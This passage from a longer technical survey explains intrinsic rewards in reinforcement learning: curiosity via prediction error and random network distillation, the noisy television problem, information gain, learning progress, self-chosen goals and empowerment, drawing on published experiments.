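rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The program stores only the weights of these networks and keeps no record of the places the agent has visited. The reward for an action in a given place fades once the forward model has learned what the action does there.

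Pathak and colleagues tested a curiosity reward in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, where the only extrinsic reward was for finding a vest. When the vest was 270 steps away by the best route, the agent without curiosity never learned to reach it, and the curious agent always did. At 350 steps, where each method had only three runs, the curious agent succeeded in two. When white noise covered 40% of the agents' view, the curious agent still achieved a perfect score on the 270-step task, while a version that predicted pixels struggled.

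In Super Mario Bros., an agent whose only reward was curiosity got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill and dodge enemies, probably because dying cut it off from new parts of the game. It never got past a pit that requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Since it had never seen anything beyond the pit, it had no reward to guide it across.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) repeated this on a larger scale, with 54 environments and no extrinsic reward. The agents did not receive a signal when a game ended, because that signal can reveal what the game rewards. The curious agent scored more points than a random one in 75% of the Atari games with an encoder like Pathak's, and in 70% with an encoder that had fixed random weights. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies became so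 long that the game software broke down.

These results partly reflect how people design games. In Breakout, hitting bricks earns points and also makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated, so an agent that seeks surprise scores points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers use novelty to guide players through a game. In games where points had little to do with exploration, the curious agent could do worse than a random one.

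### Predicting a fixed random network

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the question of what an action will do. Their program stores two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers that means nothing in particular. The predictor network f̂ learns to produce the same numbers. The reward is the squared difference between the two:

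r(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor trains only on observations the agent has encountered, so its error is small for those and similar ones, and large for anything unlike them. The reward for a place fades as the agent gains experience of it, as a count-based bonus does, but without requiring a density model.

A test with images of handwritten digits showed that a predictor's error tracks familiarity. The researchers trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and varied how many examples of the other digit it saw. The more examples it had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. The test also showed that ordinary training did not produce a predictor that copied the target perfectly on every input. Such a predictor would make the reward vanish everywhere, even in rooms the agent had never entered.

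A prediction can be wrong because the network has seen too few examples, the outcome is random, the network lacks information or is too simple, or training has not found the best weights. Only the shortage of examples indicates novelty. Randomness, missing information and an overly simple network can all add to a forward model's error, but not to the error in predicting the target's output, because the current observation fully determines that output and a network like the predictor can represent it.

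The researchers also let the novelty reward count beyond "game over", because a player who loses the game attempting a dangerous jump to a suspected secret room can still find the room next time. They did not carry over the points from the game, since the agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat this endlessly.

### Scores, and what overtook them

The table shows the mean final scores that Burda and colleagues reported for four Atari games with sparse rewards. The first three agents used the same learning algorithm. The forward-model agent predicted random features of the next screen. The earlier results exclude methods that relied on human demonstrations or access to the game's internal memory.

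| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Forward-model error | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| Random network | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Best earlier result | 3,700 | 1,813 | 15,806 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

Pseudo-counts earned the 3,700 points on Montezuma's Revenge. They reached their best score in 100 million frames, while most of the random-network runs used almost 2 billion, so comparing the two is not quite fair. The comparison with the agent that had no bonus is more informative. One agent that sought only novelty, without any points from the game, found 21 of the 24 rooms.

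However, the method earned nothing on Pitfall! and rarely finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The last room of that level is behind two locked doors. There are only four keys for six doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut and giving up the immediate reward for opening them. The novelty bonus was too small and too short-term to make this worthwhile. Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it also often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Dangerous situations are hard to reach and stay in, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and continue to earn a bonus.

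Programs that learned from human demonstrations were matching or beating experts on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. Later systems also beat random network distillation's score without demonstrations. Go-Explore stores promising states and returns to them before exploring further, and Agent57 exceeded the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Random network distillation's score is therefore of historical interest, but the method is still used. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) develops a version in which the target network also learns, and *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) uses the original bonus in its Montezuma's Revenge experiments.

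### The noisy television problem

In the table, the agent with the forward-model bonus did worse on Montezuma's Revenge than the agent with no bonus. Burda and colleagues found that it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so at the boundary between rooms the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across. The crossing therefore stayed surprising no matter how often it happened.

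An agent rewarded for prediction error will stay in front of a screen of random static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. This is called the noisy television problem, and it remains even if the agent has a perfect model. If the reward is the surprise −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome, an agent with a perfect model of a fair coin still earns 1 bit on every toss. In general, the expected reward under a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent will seek out whatever is most random.

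The large-scale study tested this literally in a maze of nine rooms, where reaching the last room earned the only extrinsic reward. An agent without curiosity never found that room, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with random features and with features like Pathak's, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

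Pathak's features had ignored white noise over 40% of the image, but they failed here because the agent controlled the television. The encoder represents whatever helps to identify the agent's action, and a change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. The features therefore have to register that the picture changed, and the forward model cannot predict which picture will come next. Filtering out things the agent cannot influence does not protect against randomness that the agent produces itself.

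Random noise can also distract agents that are rewarded for novelty. Pathak and colleagues point out that every screen of static is a new state, so exact visit counts never build up. The random network gives the predictor a fixed target for each image, but the images themselves can still be random. A television with thirty fixed pictures should stop producing reward once the predictor has learned all thirty. Static that never repeats could keep producing reward for longer, depending on how well the predictor generalises from one noisy image to the next.

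### Rewarding only what data can teach

A more principled repair is to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. Information gain rewards only the reduction of the first kind. The agent holds a set of hypotheses m about how the world works, each with a probability w(m), and updates these to w′(m) after an observation. The reward is the distance between the new beliefs and the old ones:

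IG = Σ w′(m) log₂ [w′(m) / w(m)]

Suppose an agent is rewarded for information gain and thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If it sees tails, it becomes certain that the coin is fair, and the information gain is 1 bit. Each later toss still carries 1 bit of surprise, but the information gain is zero because the agent's beliefs no longer change, so it leaves the coin alone. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) explains that the reward is low both where the agent has already learned everything and where there is nothing to learn.

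This requires the agent to consider the hypothesis that the outcomes are random. It is also hard to compute, because a neural network does not come with a list of hypotheses and their probabilities. Bellemare and colleagues proposed an approximation called prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ, which measures how much one viewing raises the density model's probability for a screen. They proved that, for a broad class of density models,

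information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N̂

This connects information gain to counting, but it also implies that an agent seeking immediate information gain explores too little in theory. Kolter and Ng had already shown that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too early. After 100 visits, 1/N is 0.01, while 1/√N is still 0.1. The objection does not apply to an agent that plans to maximise its total future information gain.

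Experiments have given mixed results for information gain. In Pathak and colleagues' test in the maze with the vest 270 steps away, their agent averaged 100%, while VIME, which approximates information gain, averaged 46.1%. VIME's learning algorithm averaged 26.0% without a bonus. But VIME used a different learning algorithm from Pathak's agent, and its results came from other researchers' work, so the gap does not show that forward-model error is the better reward. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty, both in a small world with a table of states and with Dreamer, an agent that learns a neural model of its world.

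Other fixes estimate the noise directly. The agents in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimate how much of their prediction error is due to randomness, so that this part does not attract them. In a grid of rooms, one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer states as a result, but the agents that allowed for noise were hardly affected. The survey *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) describes rewarding the variance of prediction errors instead of their size. Another option is to reward learning progress.

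### When curiosity helps

None of these rewards is best in every environment. In the 2024 version of their simulation study, Gruaz et al. found that each reward's performance depended heavily on the environment's structure, but agents that sought both novelty and information gain always came close to the best performance. This makes sense given how the two rewards fail. A novelty reward keeps sending the agent to rarely visited places after its beliefs have settled, while information gain gives no reward for randomness that the agent already understands.

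Any claim that curiosity is optimal for animals needs to specify the measure of success. An agent might aim to visit every state, build an accurate model or find a reward quickly, and a curiosity reward that serves one of these aims well may serve another badly.

Similar choices arise when engineers use reinforcement learning to train language models. A model rewarded only for a correct final answer may earn nothing on a difficult problem, as an agent may in Montezuma's Revenge. An exploration bonus could encourage it to try different approaches. Counting how often each answer appears would not work, because two long answers almost never match word for word. A bonus for improbable text would recreate the noisy television problem by rewarding random strings of words. The bonus would have to reward new arguments rather than new wordings of the same argument. It would also have to be small enough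 that an original wrong answer earned less than a familiar right one.

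## Rewards for learning progress and self-chosen goals

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a noisy television, because a large error does not reveal whether the agent could ever reduce it. Learning progress is the rate at which the error falls. The simplest measure compares two stretches of recent experience:

learning progress = mean error in the earlier stretch − mean error in the later stretch

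Suppose a robot can watch static on a screen (A), look at a familiar wall (B) or push a ball (C), and its errors range from 0 to 1.

| Activity | Earlier error | Later error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B: wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C: ball | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error will keep watching static, which it can never learn to predict, but if it is rewarded for reducing its error, it will play with a ball instead. Once it stops getting better at predicting the ball, that reward drops to zero and the robot moves on to something else. The reward therefore determines the order in which the robot learns, without a teacher who knows which activities are hard.

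### Compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) explains how he arrived at the idea of rewarding learning progress. His first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors. This design optimistically assumed that a predictor improves wherever its errors are large. The 1991 design added a model that learned to forecast changes in the predictor. Static caused large errors but changed the predictor little in the long run, so the model learned to forecast little progress from it.

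The 2008 paper extends the idea from prediction to compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and done, and looks for a short program that reproduces this history. Any regularity in the history makes a shorter program possible. When the agent replaces an old program with a better one, it earns the number of bits saved:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is the history and C(p, h) is the length in bits of a program p that reproduces it.

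Suppose the history is 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A program that lists the results needs about 1,000 bits. Once the agent notices the bias, it can use a code that needs about 0.47 bits per toss, or 470 in all. Its reward is about 530 bits, minus the few needed to describe the code. Later tosses remain uncertain but bring almost no further reward. A fair coin brings no reward, because no code shortens the list. Memorising the results would not help, because the memorised list would count as part of the program.

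What counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, but a short program can compute all of them. An agent that found this program would earn a large reward, while a simpler agent would earn none.

Because the agent tests both programs on the same history, any difference in their results must come from learning and not from a change in what the agent is observing. But the test takes a lot of computation. The history keeps growing, and each evaluation may take many time steps, so the reward can arrive long after the actions that led to it. The learning algorithm then has to work out which actions those were. Schmidhuber leaves to future work the problem of measuring progress accurately without constantly re-testing on the whole history.

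He also applies the principle to beauty, music, science and jokes. He argues that an object is more beautiful to an observer when the observer needs fewer bits to encode it, and that it is interesting as long as that number is falling. These explanations are informal, but he suggests testing them by asking people how rewarding a task feels and checking whether the feeling is strongest when their predictions are improving fastest. He also assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent later, and sets aside cases in which curiosity does harm.

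### Comparing like with like

Estimating progress from errors as they occur takes less computation, but a change of activity can then look like learning. If the robot in the example turned from the static to the wall, its error would drop from 0.9 to 0.1. This drop of 0.8 would look like four times the progress the ball offers, although the robot would have learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues criticised earlier systems for this fault, which would make a robot with several activities concentrate on switching between them.

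Their own algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within one kind of situation, and it learns the kinds from the robot's experience. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers (its sensor readings and motor settings), along with what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to a single region. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences, for instance 250, the algorithm splits it in two at some value of one of the numbers, such as the angle of the head. It chooses the split that leaves the least variation in outcomes within the two parts, so situations with similar consequences tend to be grouped together.

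Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Separate predictors limit forgetting, because what the robot learns about gripping objects cannot overwrite what it has learned about making sounds. Progress in a region is the difference between two averages:

LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Here ē(t) is the mean error over roughly the last 25 experiences in the region, and τ is typically 15 experiences. The count t advances only when the robot acts in that region, so the robot can leave and resume the comparison when it returns. Before each action, the robot identifies the region each possible action belongs to and picks the action with the highest expected progress.

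The averages smooth out chance fluctuations but make the estimate slow. The robot needs about 40 experiences in a region to fill both averages, and by then it may have learned what there was to learn. When a region splits in two, each half inherits the original region's error list. The robot therefore has an estimate for each half straight away, though it is based partly on situations that now belong to the other half.

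In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues tried the algorithm on a real Sony AIBO robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash with its paw. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, and it chose the direction and strength of these movements.

Its behaviour typically developed in the same order. It began by moving at random, because the algorithm had not yet divided its experience into useful regions. It then concentrated on one type of movement at a time, without aiming at anything. Next it aimed its movements at the toys, but did not match the movement to the toy. Finally, it bit the toy it could bite and bashed the one that swung when hit.

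The engineers did not program this order, but they supplied biting and bashing as ready-made movements with a few adjustable settings, so the robot only had to discover where and how to use them. A reward for learning progress can evidently organise the exploration of a few given abilities. It is much harder to say whether it would lead a robot to develop such movements from individual motor commands.

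### Goals that an agent sets itself

Schmidhuber recalls learning to juggle three balls, at first for one second, then two, then four, and grinning in the mirror whenever he improved. He attributes the grin to the new regularity in what he was seeing. A simpler explanation is that he was getting better at something he had decided to do. If so, he was responding to progress in his competence as well as in his predictions.

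Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey artificial agents of this kind. They call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and learns to reach them. In their framework, a goal is a pair

g = (z_g, R_g)

where z_g is a compact description of the goal and R_g is a function that measures how far the agent has achieved it. The description might be a position in a maze, an image of the desired result or a sentence such as "find a red object". The policy takes it as an extra input, so a single network can learn to pursue many goals. A skill, in this framework, is a goal together with a policy for reaching it.

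Most bonuses for novelty and surprise are meant to help an agent with one particular task. Self-generated goals usually have a broader purpose, which Colas and colleagues describe as building a wide repertoire of skills before anyone knows which tasks will come. They also point out that engineers can often make an ordinary multi-goal agent autotelic by moving the goal generator inside it. The goals are then the agent's own only in a limited sense, because its program picks them but a designer may still have written the list of options and the test for success.

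Choosing goals well matters because many are already easy and others may be impossible. An agent can estimate its progress on a goal as

LP(g) = P_now(g) − P_earlier(g)

where P(g) is its probability of reaching the goal. If the agent always fails, its progress is zero, whether the goal is impossible or merely difficult. The agent therefore needs some other reason to keep trying until its first success, such as novelty or a fixed share of random choices.

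The formula also doesn't account for how useful a skill is. An agent that improves equally fast at stacking cups and opening doors will practise both the same amount, even if every later task requires opening doors. A designer could give opening doors more weight, but would then have to know in advance which skills will be useful, and self-chosen goals were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

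Forgetting also distorts rewards for learning progress. Suppose the agent's success at a goal falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while it practises something else. Its measured progress is −0.4, so it has even less reason to return to the skill it is losing. If it does return, it earns 0.4 for relearning, although it ends up no more competent than it was before forgetting.

A common remedy is to use the absolute value, |P_now − P_earlier|, which makes a declining skill as attractive as an improving one. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) recommends this for models of human and animal curiosity as well, because results in machine learning suggest that the usual formula may be suboptimal. The absolute value helps an agent maintain its skills, but the agent could in principle keep earning reward by forgetting and relearning the same thing.

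### Estimating progress on thousands of goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses how an agent could estimate its learning progress when it has too many goals to test. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters. It acted in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, where it could move to objects, pick them up and release them. The easiest instructions were to grasp something. Growing a plant required water, growing a herbivore required a plant, and growing a carnivore required a herbivore.

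Each goal combined an instruction with a particular set of objects. The main experiment had 25,000 goals, and 80% of them were impossible because a necessary object was missing. For example, the instruction might be to grow a lion when there was no water. Only 0.1% of the goals, or about 25, involved carnivores.

An agent that picked goals at random would try each one about 20 times in 500,000 attempts, too few to track a changing success rate. Testing every goal regularly would be accurate but would take far too many episodes. Even testing a sample from each category took 2,048 episodes per category after every 1,000 episodes of training.

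MAGELLAN instead trains the language model to predict its own success. The model reads the goal, and a small network converts the model's internal representation of it into a probability of success. Gaven and colleagues trained both on the outcomes of recent attempts. During training, similar goals came to have similar representations, so success with one plant also raised the prediction for other plants. The program measures progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current prediction and one from a saved older version of the predictor. It then favours goals with more progress, but picks a share at random, which falls from 100% to 20%.

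Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made categories that reached 90% success on every type of goal. On goals that were not used in training, its predicted success rates were wrong by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal. MAGELLAN was least accurate for carnivores, with an error of 0.30.

A method that used categories supplied by the researchers learned even faster. It had a large advantage because the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one category, which the agent could quickly learn to avoid.

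Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals partway through training. When the agent was improving at growing carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar, so the agent kept practising them and did about as well as with human-made categories. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no estimate of progress to carry over, and the human-made categories led to new progress sooner.

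Little-Zoo is a favourable test in that its world is deterministic and impossible goals always fail, so a predictor can learn to give them a probability of zero. Goals that sometimes succeed by luck would be harder to dismiss. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world. Their agent also chose its goals from a list the researchers had drawn up, rather than inventing them.

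### Do people follow learning progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 people choose among four guessing games. In each game, players guessed which of two foods a monster from one family liked. One visible feature determined the answer in the first game. The second game added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth the answers were random, so nobody could learn that game. After 15 compulsory rounds of each game, participants made 250 free choices.

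The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play whatever they liked. The group expecting a test spent 37% of its time on the unlearnable game, and the other group spent 23%. Those expecting a test still learned more overall, and 88 of them mastered all three learnable games. Of those free to choose, 52 also did so, which suggests that many people will challenge themselves without being asked.

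To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each game as

U = w_PC · PC + w_LP · LP

where PC is the proportion of correct answers in the last 15 rounds of that game, and LP is the change in this proportion between the earlier and later part of those rounds. They estimated the two weights separately for each person. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for 71% of the people expecting a test and 74% of the others.

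This is good evidence that progress influences people's choices, but not that most people seek it. The average weight on progress was only slightly above zero in both groups, and weights varied widely between participants, so many were probably indifferent to progress or avoided it.

People who mainly followed progress also learned more than people who mainly chose games in which they made many mistakes. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% in the second group, which spent more time on the random game. However, Ten and colleagues grouped people afterwards by their choices. Someone with a talent for the third game would improve at it and might therefore keep playing it, so talent could explain part of the difference.

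Fifteen rounds is also a short window. A player who guesses at random will be right half the time on average, but luck alone will typically make the proportions in the two parts of the window differ by about 20 percentage points, as much as the ball's progress in the earlier example. These false gains and losses cancel out over time when progress is signed, but with absolute values they would keep making the random game look promising. A longer window would reduce the problem but detect real learning later.

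Other experiments had similar results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were learning more from it. Their choice of where to go next depended on how much progress they expected there and on how new the environment looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that progress and novelty similarly influenced 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The children who cared more about progress tended to learn better.

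Combining novelty and learning progress as motives makes sense. Novelty can lead a learner to try an activity in which it has made no progress yet, and the learner can then decide whether to continue based on its progress. Belikov similarly argues that intrinsic objectives may compensate for one another's failures.

### A zebrafish that gives up and tries again

When a larval zebrafish sees its surroundings move as if a current were carrying it backwards, it swims to hold its position. If experimenters hold its head still, so that swimming does not change what it sees, the fish eventually stops, later tries again, and keeps alternating between swimming and resting. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this behaviour by giving a simulated fish an intrinsic reward.

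Their agent has two forward models. It learns the first while swimming freely, and the researchers then freeze it. It learns the second with its head held still. When the agent swims, the first model predicts that the scene will shift and the second predicts that it will not. When the agent rests, the two models largely agree. The reward is

r = |ε̂ − ε|

where ε is the current mismatch between the two predictions and ε̂ is a running average of recent mismatches. When the agent starts to swim, the mismatch jumps above its average and the agent earns a reward. As the average catches up, the reward fades. Stopping then makes the mismatch fall below the average, which earns another reward.

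With this reward, the agent learned to alternate stably between swimming and resting within 10 million steps. Agents with other intrinsic rewards, including prediction error, random network distillation and ordinary learning progress, eventually settled into constant activity or constant rest. Keller and colleagues also compared the agent's artificial neurons with recordings of neurons and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, in real fish. They matched each recorded cell to the artificial neuron with the most similar activity. By this measure, the agent accounted for nearly all the variation that a model could be expected to explain.

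A later version of the paper, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, emphasises that the agent matched the fish without any training on behavioural or neural data. That is impressive, but the researchers built in some of the alternation. While the agent was learning the first model, they rewarded it for resting after it regained its position. They also penalised effort throughout and chose an absolute value for the reward to encourage switching. The resemblance to the brain is harder to attribute to these choices, although any agent that switches like the fish may share some of the broad changes in activity that accompany switching.

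The reward resembles learning progress in form but does not depend on learning. Because the frozen model never changes, swimming keeps producing a mismatch however well the agent understands its situation. Under ordinary learning progress, the reward runs out once the agent has learned that swimming has no effect, so the agent has no reason to check again. A real fish that stopped checking would not notice if swimming began to work.

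## Empowerment as a measure of control

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over what it senses. The zebrafish with its head held still has lost control over what it sees, and this would be true even if it had nothing left to learn about its surroundings.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they know this without imagining the rest of their lives with and without it. Similarly, an agent could prefer situations that leave it more options, as a rough way to prepare for whatever comes. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that an agent could compute from its immediate surroundings without having a task, and that applied to cases as different as the sugar around a bacterium and the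 money in a bank account.

### The capacity of a channel

In information theory, a channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, such as a telephone line. Its capacity is the most information it can carry per use when the sender chooses signals in the best possible way. Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a channel from the agent to itself. The agent's next n actions are the signal, and the agent receives it later through its own sensors. The empowerment of a state s is

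𝓔ₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Y | s)

where Y is the observation that follows the last action, and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to sequences of n actions. Written as a difference between two entropies, this is

I(A₁…Aₙ; Y | s) = H(Y | s) − H(Y | A₁…Aₙ, s)

The first term is the variety of outcomes, and the second is their remaining unpredictability once the actions are known.

The agent in the earlier grid example moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Without noise, the second term is zero, and the first is largest when all the cells where the agent could end up are equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of these cells.

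| Starting position | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 cells, 2 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

An agent that prefers states with high empowerment will therefore leave the corner.

Suppose the open floor is slippery. Each move takes the agent to the intended cell with probability 0.7, and to each of the other three neighbouring cells with probability 0.1. The variety of outcomes is still 2 bits, but 1.36 bits of unpredictability remain once the move is known, so one-step empowerment falls to about 0.64 bits. If the move has no effect on where the agent ends up, as in the earlier slippery-floor example, empowerment is zero.

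*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that a capacity is strictly a claim about repeated use, so an agent can have 0.64 bits of control even though a choice between two outcomes is worth a whole bit. If someone put the agent back in the same cell 1,000 times, it could use the cells where it ended up to send a message of roughly 640 bits, with few errors. On any single attempt, it might still end up in the wrong place.

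The probabilities in the empowerment formula must describe what happens when the agent chooses its actions freely, not what usually accompanies those actions. For example, people carrying umbrellas get rained on more often than people without them, so umbrellas provide information about the weather. But picking up an umbrella doesn't cause rain, so this correlation doesn't increase empowerment.

### Computing the maximum

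In the two-step example, there are 16 sequences of moves but only nine possible final cells. If the agent picked sequences uniformly at random, it would end up back where it started a quarter of the time, because four sequences lead there. The mutual information would then be 3 bits, below the maximum of 3.17. To reach the maximum, the agent has to favour sequences whose final cells are harder to reach by chance.

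The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best probabilities by repeated adjustment:

1. Give every sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(y|a) log₂ [p(y|a) / p(y)], where p(y) is the current overall probability of outcome y. This number is large if the sequence leads to outcomes that the others rarely produce.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
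4. Repeat the second and third steps until the average of d(a) stops rising. That average is the empowerment.

On the open floor, only one sequence leads two cells up, so that cell starts with a probability of 1/16 and the sequence scores 4 bits. Up-left and left-up both lead to the same diagonal cell, and each scores 3 bits. The four sequences that return to the start score 2 bits each. The third step multiplies the probabilities of these three kinds of sequence by 16, 8 and 4 respectively. After rescaling, all nine cells have a probability of 1/9, and the average score is 3.17 bits. One round is enough here because there is no noise, but with noise the algorithm generally needs more rounds.

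The computation needed to calculate empowerment depends mainly on the number of action sequences, which grows exponentially with the horizon n. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 10 million of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. In a grid without noise, a program can avoid most of this work by counting reachable cells. With noise, it needs the probability of each outcome for every sequence. An agent guided by empowerment also has to repeat the calculation for every state it might move to next.

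When states are continuous, calculating empowerment over even a single step takes a lot of computation. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), a program must estimate the terms by sampling, which is too slow for a robot to use as it moves. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends those by further steps. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, provide a more efficient algorithm for calculating such quantities. Other researchers train neural networks to estimate empowerment in environments too large for exact calculation.

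### Horizon, sensors and knowledge

Klyubin and colleagues first demonstrated the measure in a 10 × 10 maze, where the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. With a horizon of five steps, empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with higher empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to the other cells in the maze. An agent could therefore learn something about the whole maze by calculating only five steps ahead. This works only if distant parts of the world resemble nearby ones, because nothing beyond the horizon affects the empowerment value.

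A very short horizon hides important differences between states. With one step, an agent in a tiny room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. A very long horizon also hides them. With 100 steps, the agent could reach all 100 cells of the maze from anywhere, so every cell would have an empowerment of 6.64 bits and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings that can do everything see no structure in the world.

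An agent's sensors affect its empowerment as much as the horizon does. In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of a grid and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense it.

| | The agent can sense the box | The agent cannot sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can push it** | Higher empowerment near the box | Same empowerment everywhere |
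| **The agent cannot push it** | Lower empowerment near the box | Lower empowerment near the box |

A movable box gives the agent more possible outcomes, because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. This raises empowerment only if the agent can tell those outcomes apart. A fixed box is just an obstacle, and sensing it does not change the agent's empowerment.

Salge and colleagues describe a further experiment in which a genetic algorithm placed an agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. The sensors detected a substance whose concentration was highest at the centre of the world. As the agent's starting point moved away from the centre, the best arrangement changed from one that roughly located the centre to one that indicated only the centre's direction.

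Better sensors can make the measure less useful. If the agent could sense a record of all its past actions, every sequence would lead to a different observation, and empowerment would be the same everywhere. Designers therefore have to decide which outcomes count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this decision in the formula as a "sensor" that picks out the relevant parts of the future state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves an agent's health and hunger out of the calculation in a survival game, because precise control over health would include being able to reduce it. Empowerment doesn't require a task, but this choice reflects some of the designer's views about what is worth controlling.

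Empowerment can also depend on what the agent knows. Suppose a light switch works normally in half the rooms of a building and is wired backwards in the other half. The switch gives 1 bit of control over the light to someone who knows which kind of room they are in, but none to someone who doesn't, since up and down are equally likely to turn the light on. Salge and colleagues define versions of empowerment for both cases, and knowing more about the current state can never lower average empowerment.

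### Acting blindly or reacting on the way

The original definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to a sequence of actions and receives no feedback until the end. In closed-loop versions, the agent can react to what it observes along the way.

*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) shows why this matters with a simulated "Windy Bridge". A three-step bridge connects a narrow area on the left with a large open area on the right. There is water on both sides, and an agent that falls in can no longer do anything. With probability 0.3, the wind moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell.

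An agent that has to plan every step in advance cannot correct for the wind, so many of its planned walks end in the water. Open-loop empowerment therefore falls towards the middle of the bridge. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment will stay on the left, even though it would have far more options on the right.

Process empowerment replaces fixed sequences with policies that can respond to each observation:

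𝓔(s₀) = max I(Sₜ₊₁; S₁…Sₜ, A₀…Aₜ | s₀)

Here the maximum is over the probabilities of each action given everything the agent has observed and done so far. On the same bridge, process empowerment rises steadily from left to right. It equals open-loop empowerment when there is no wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

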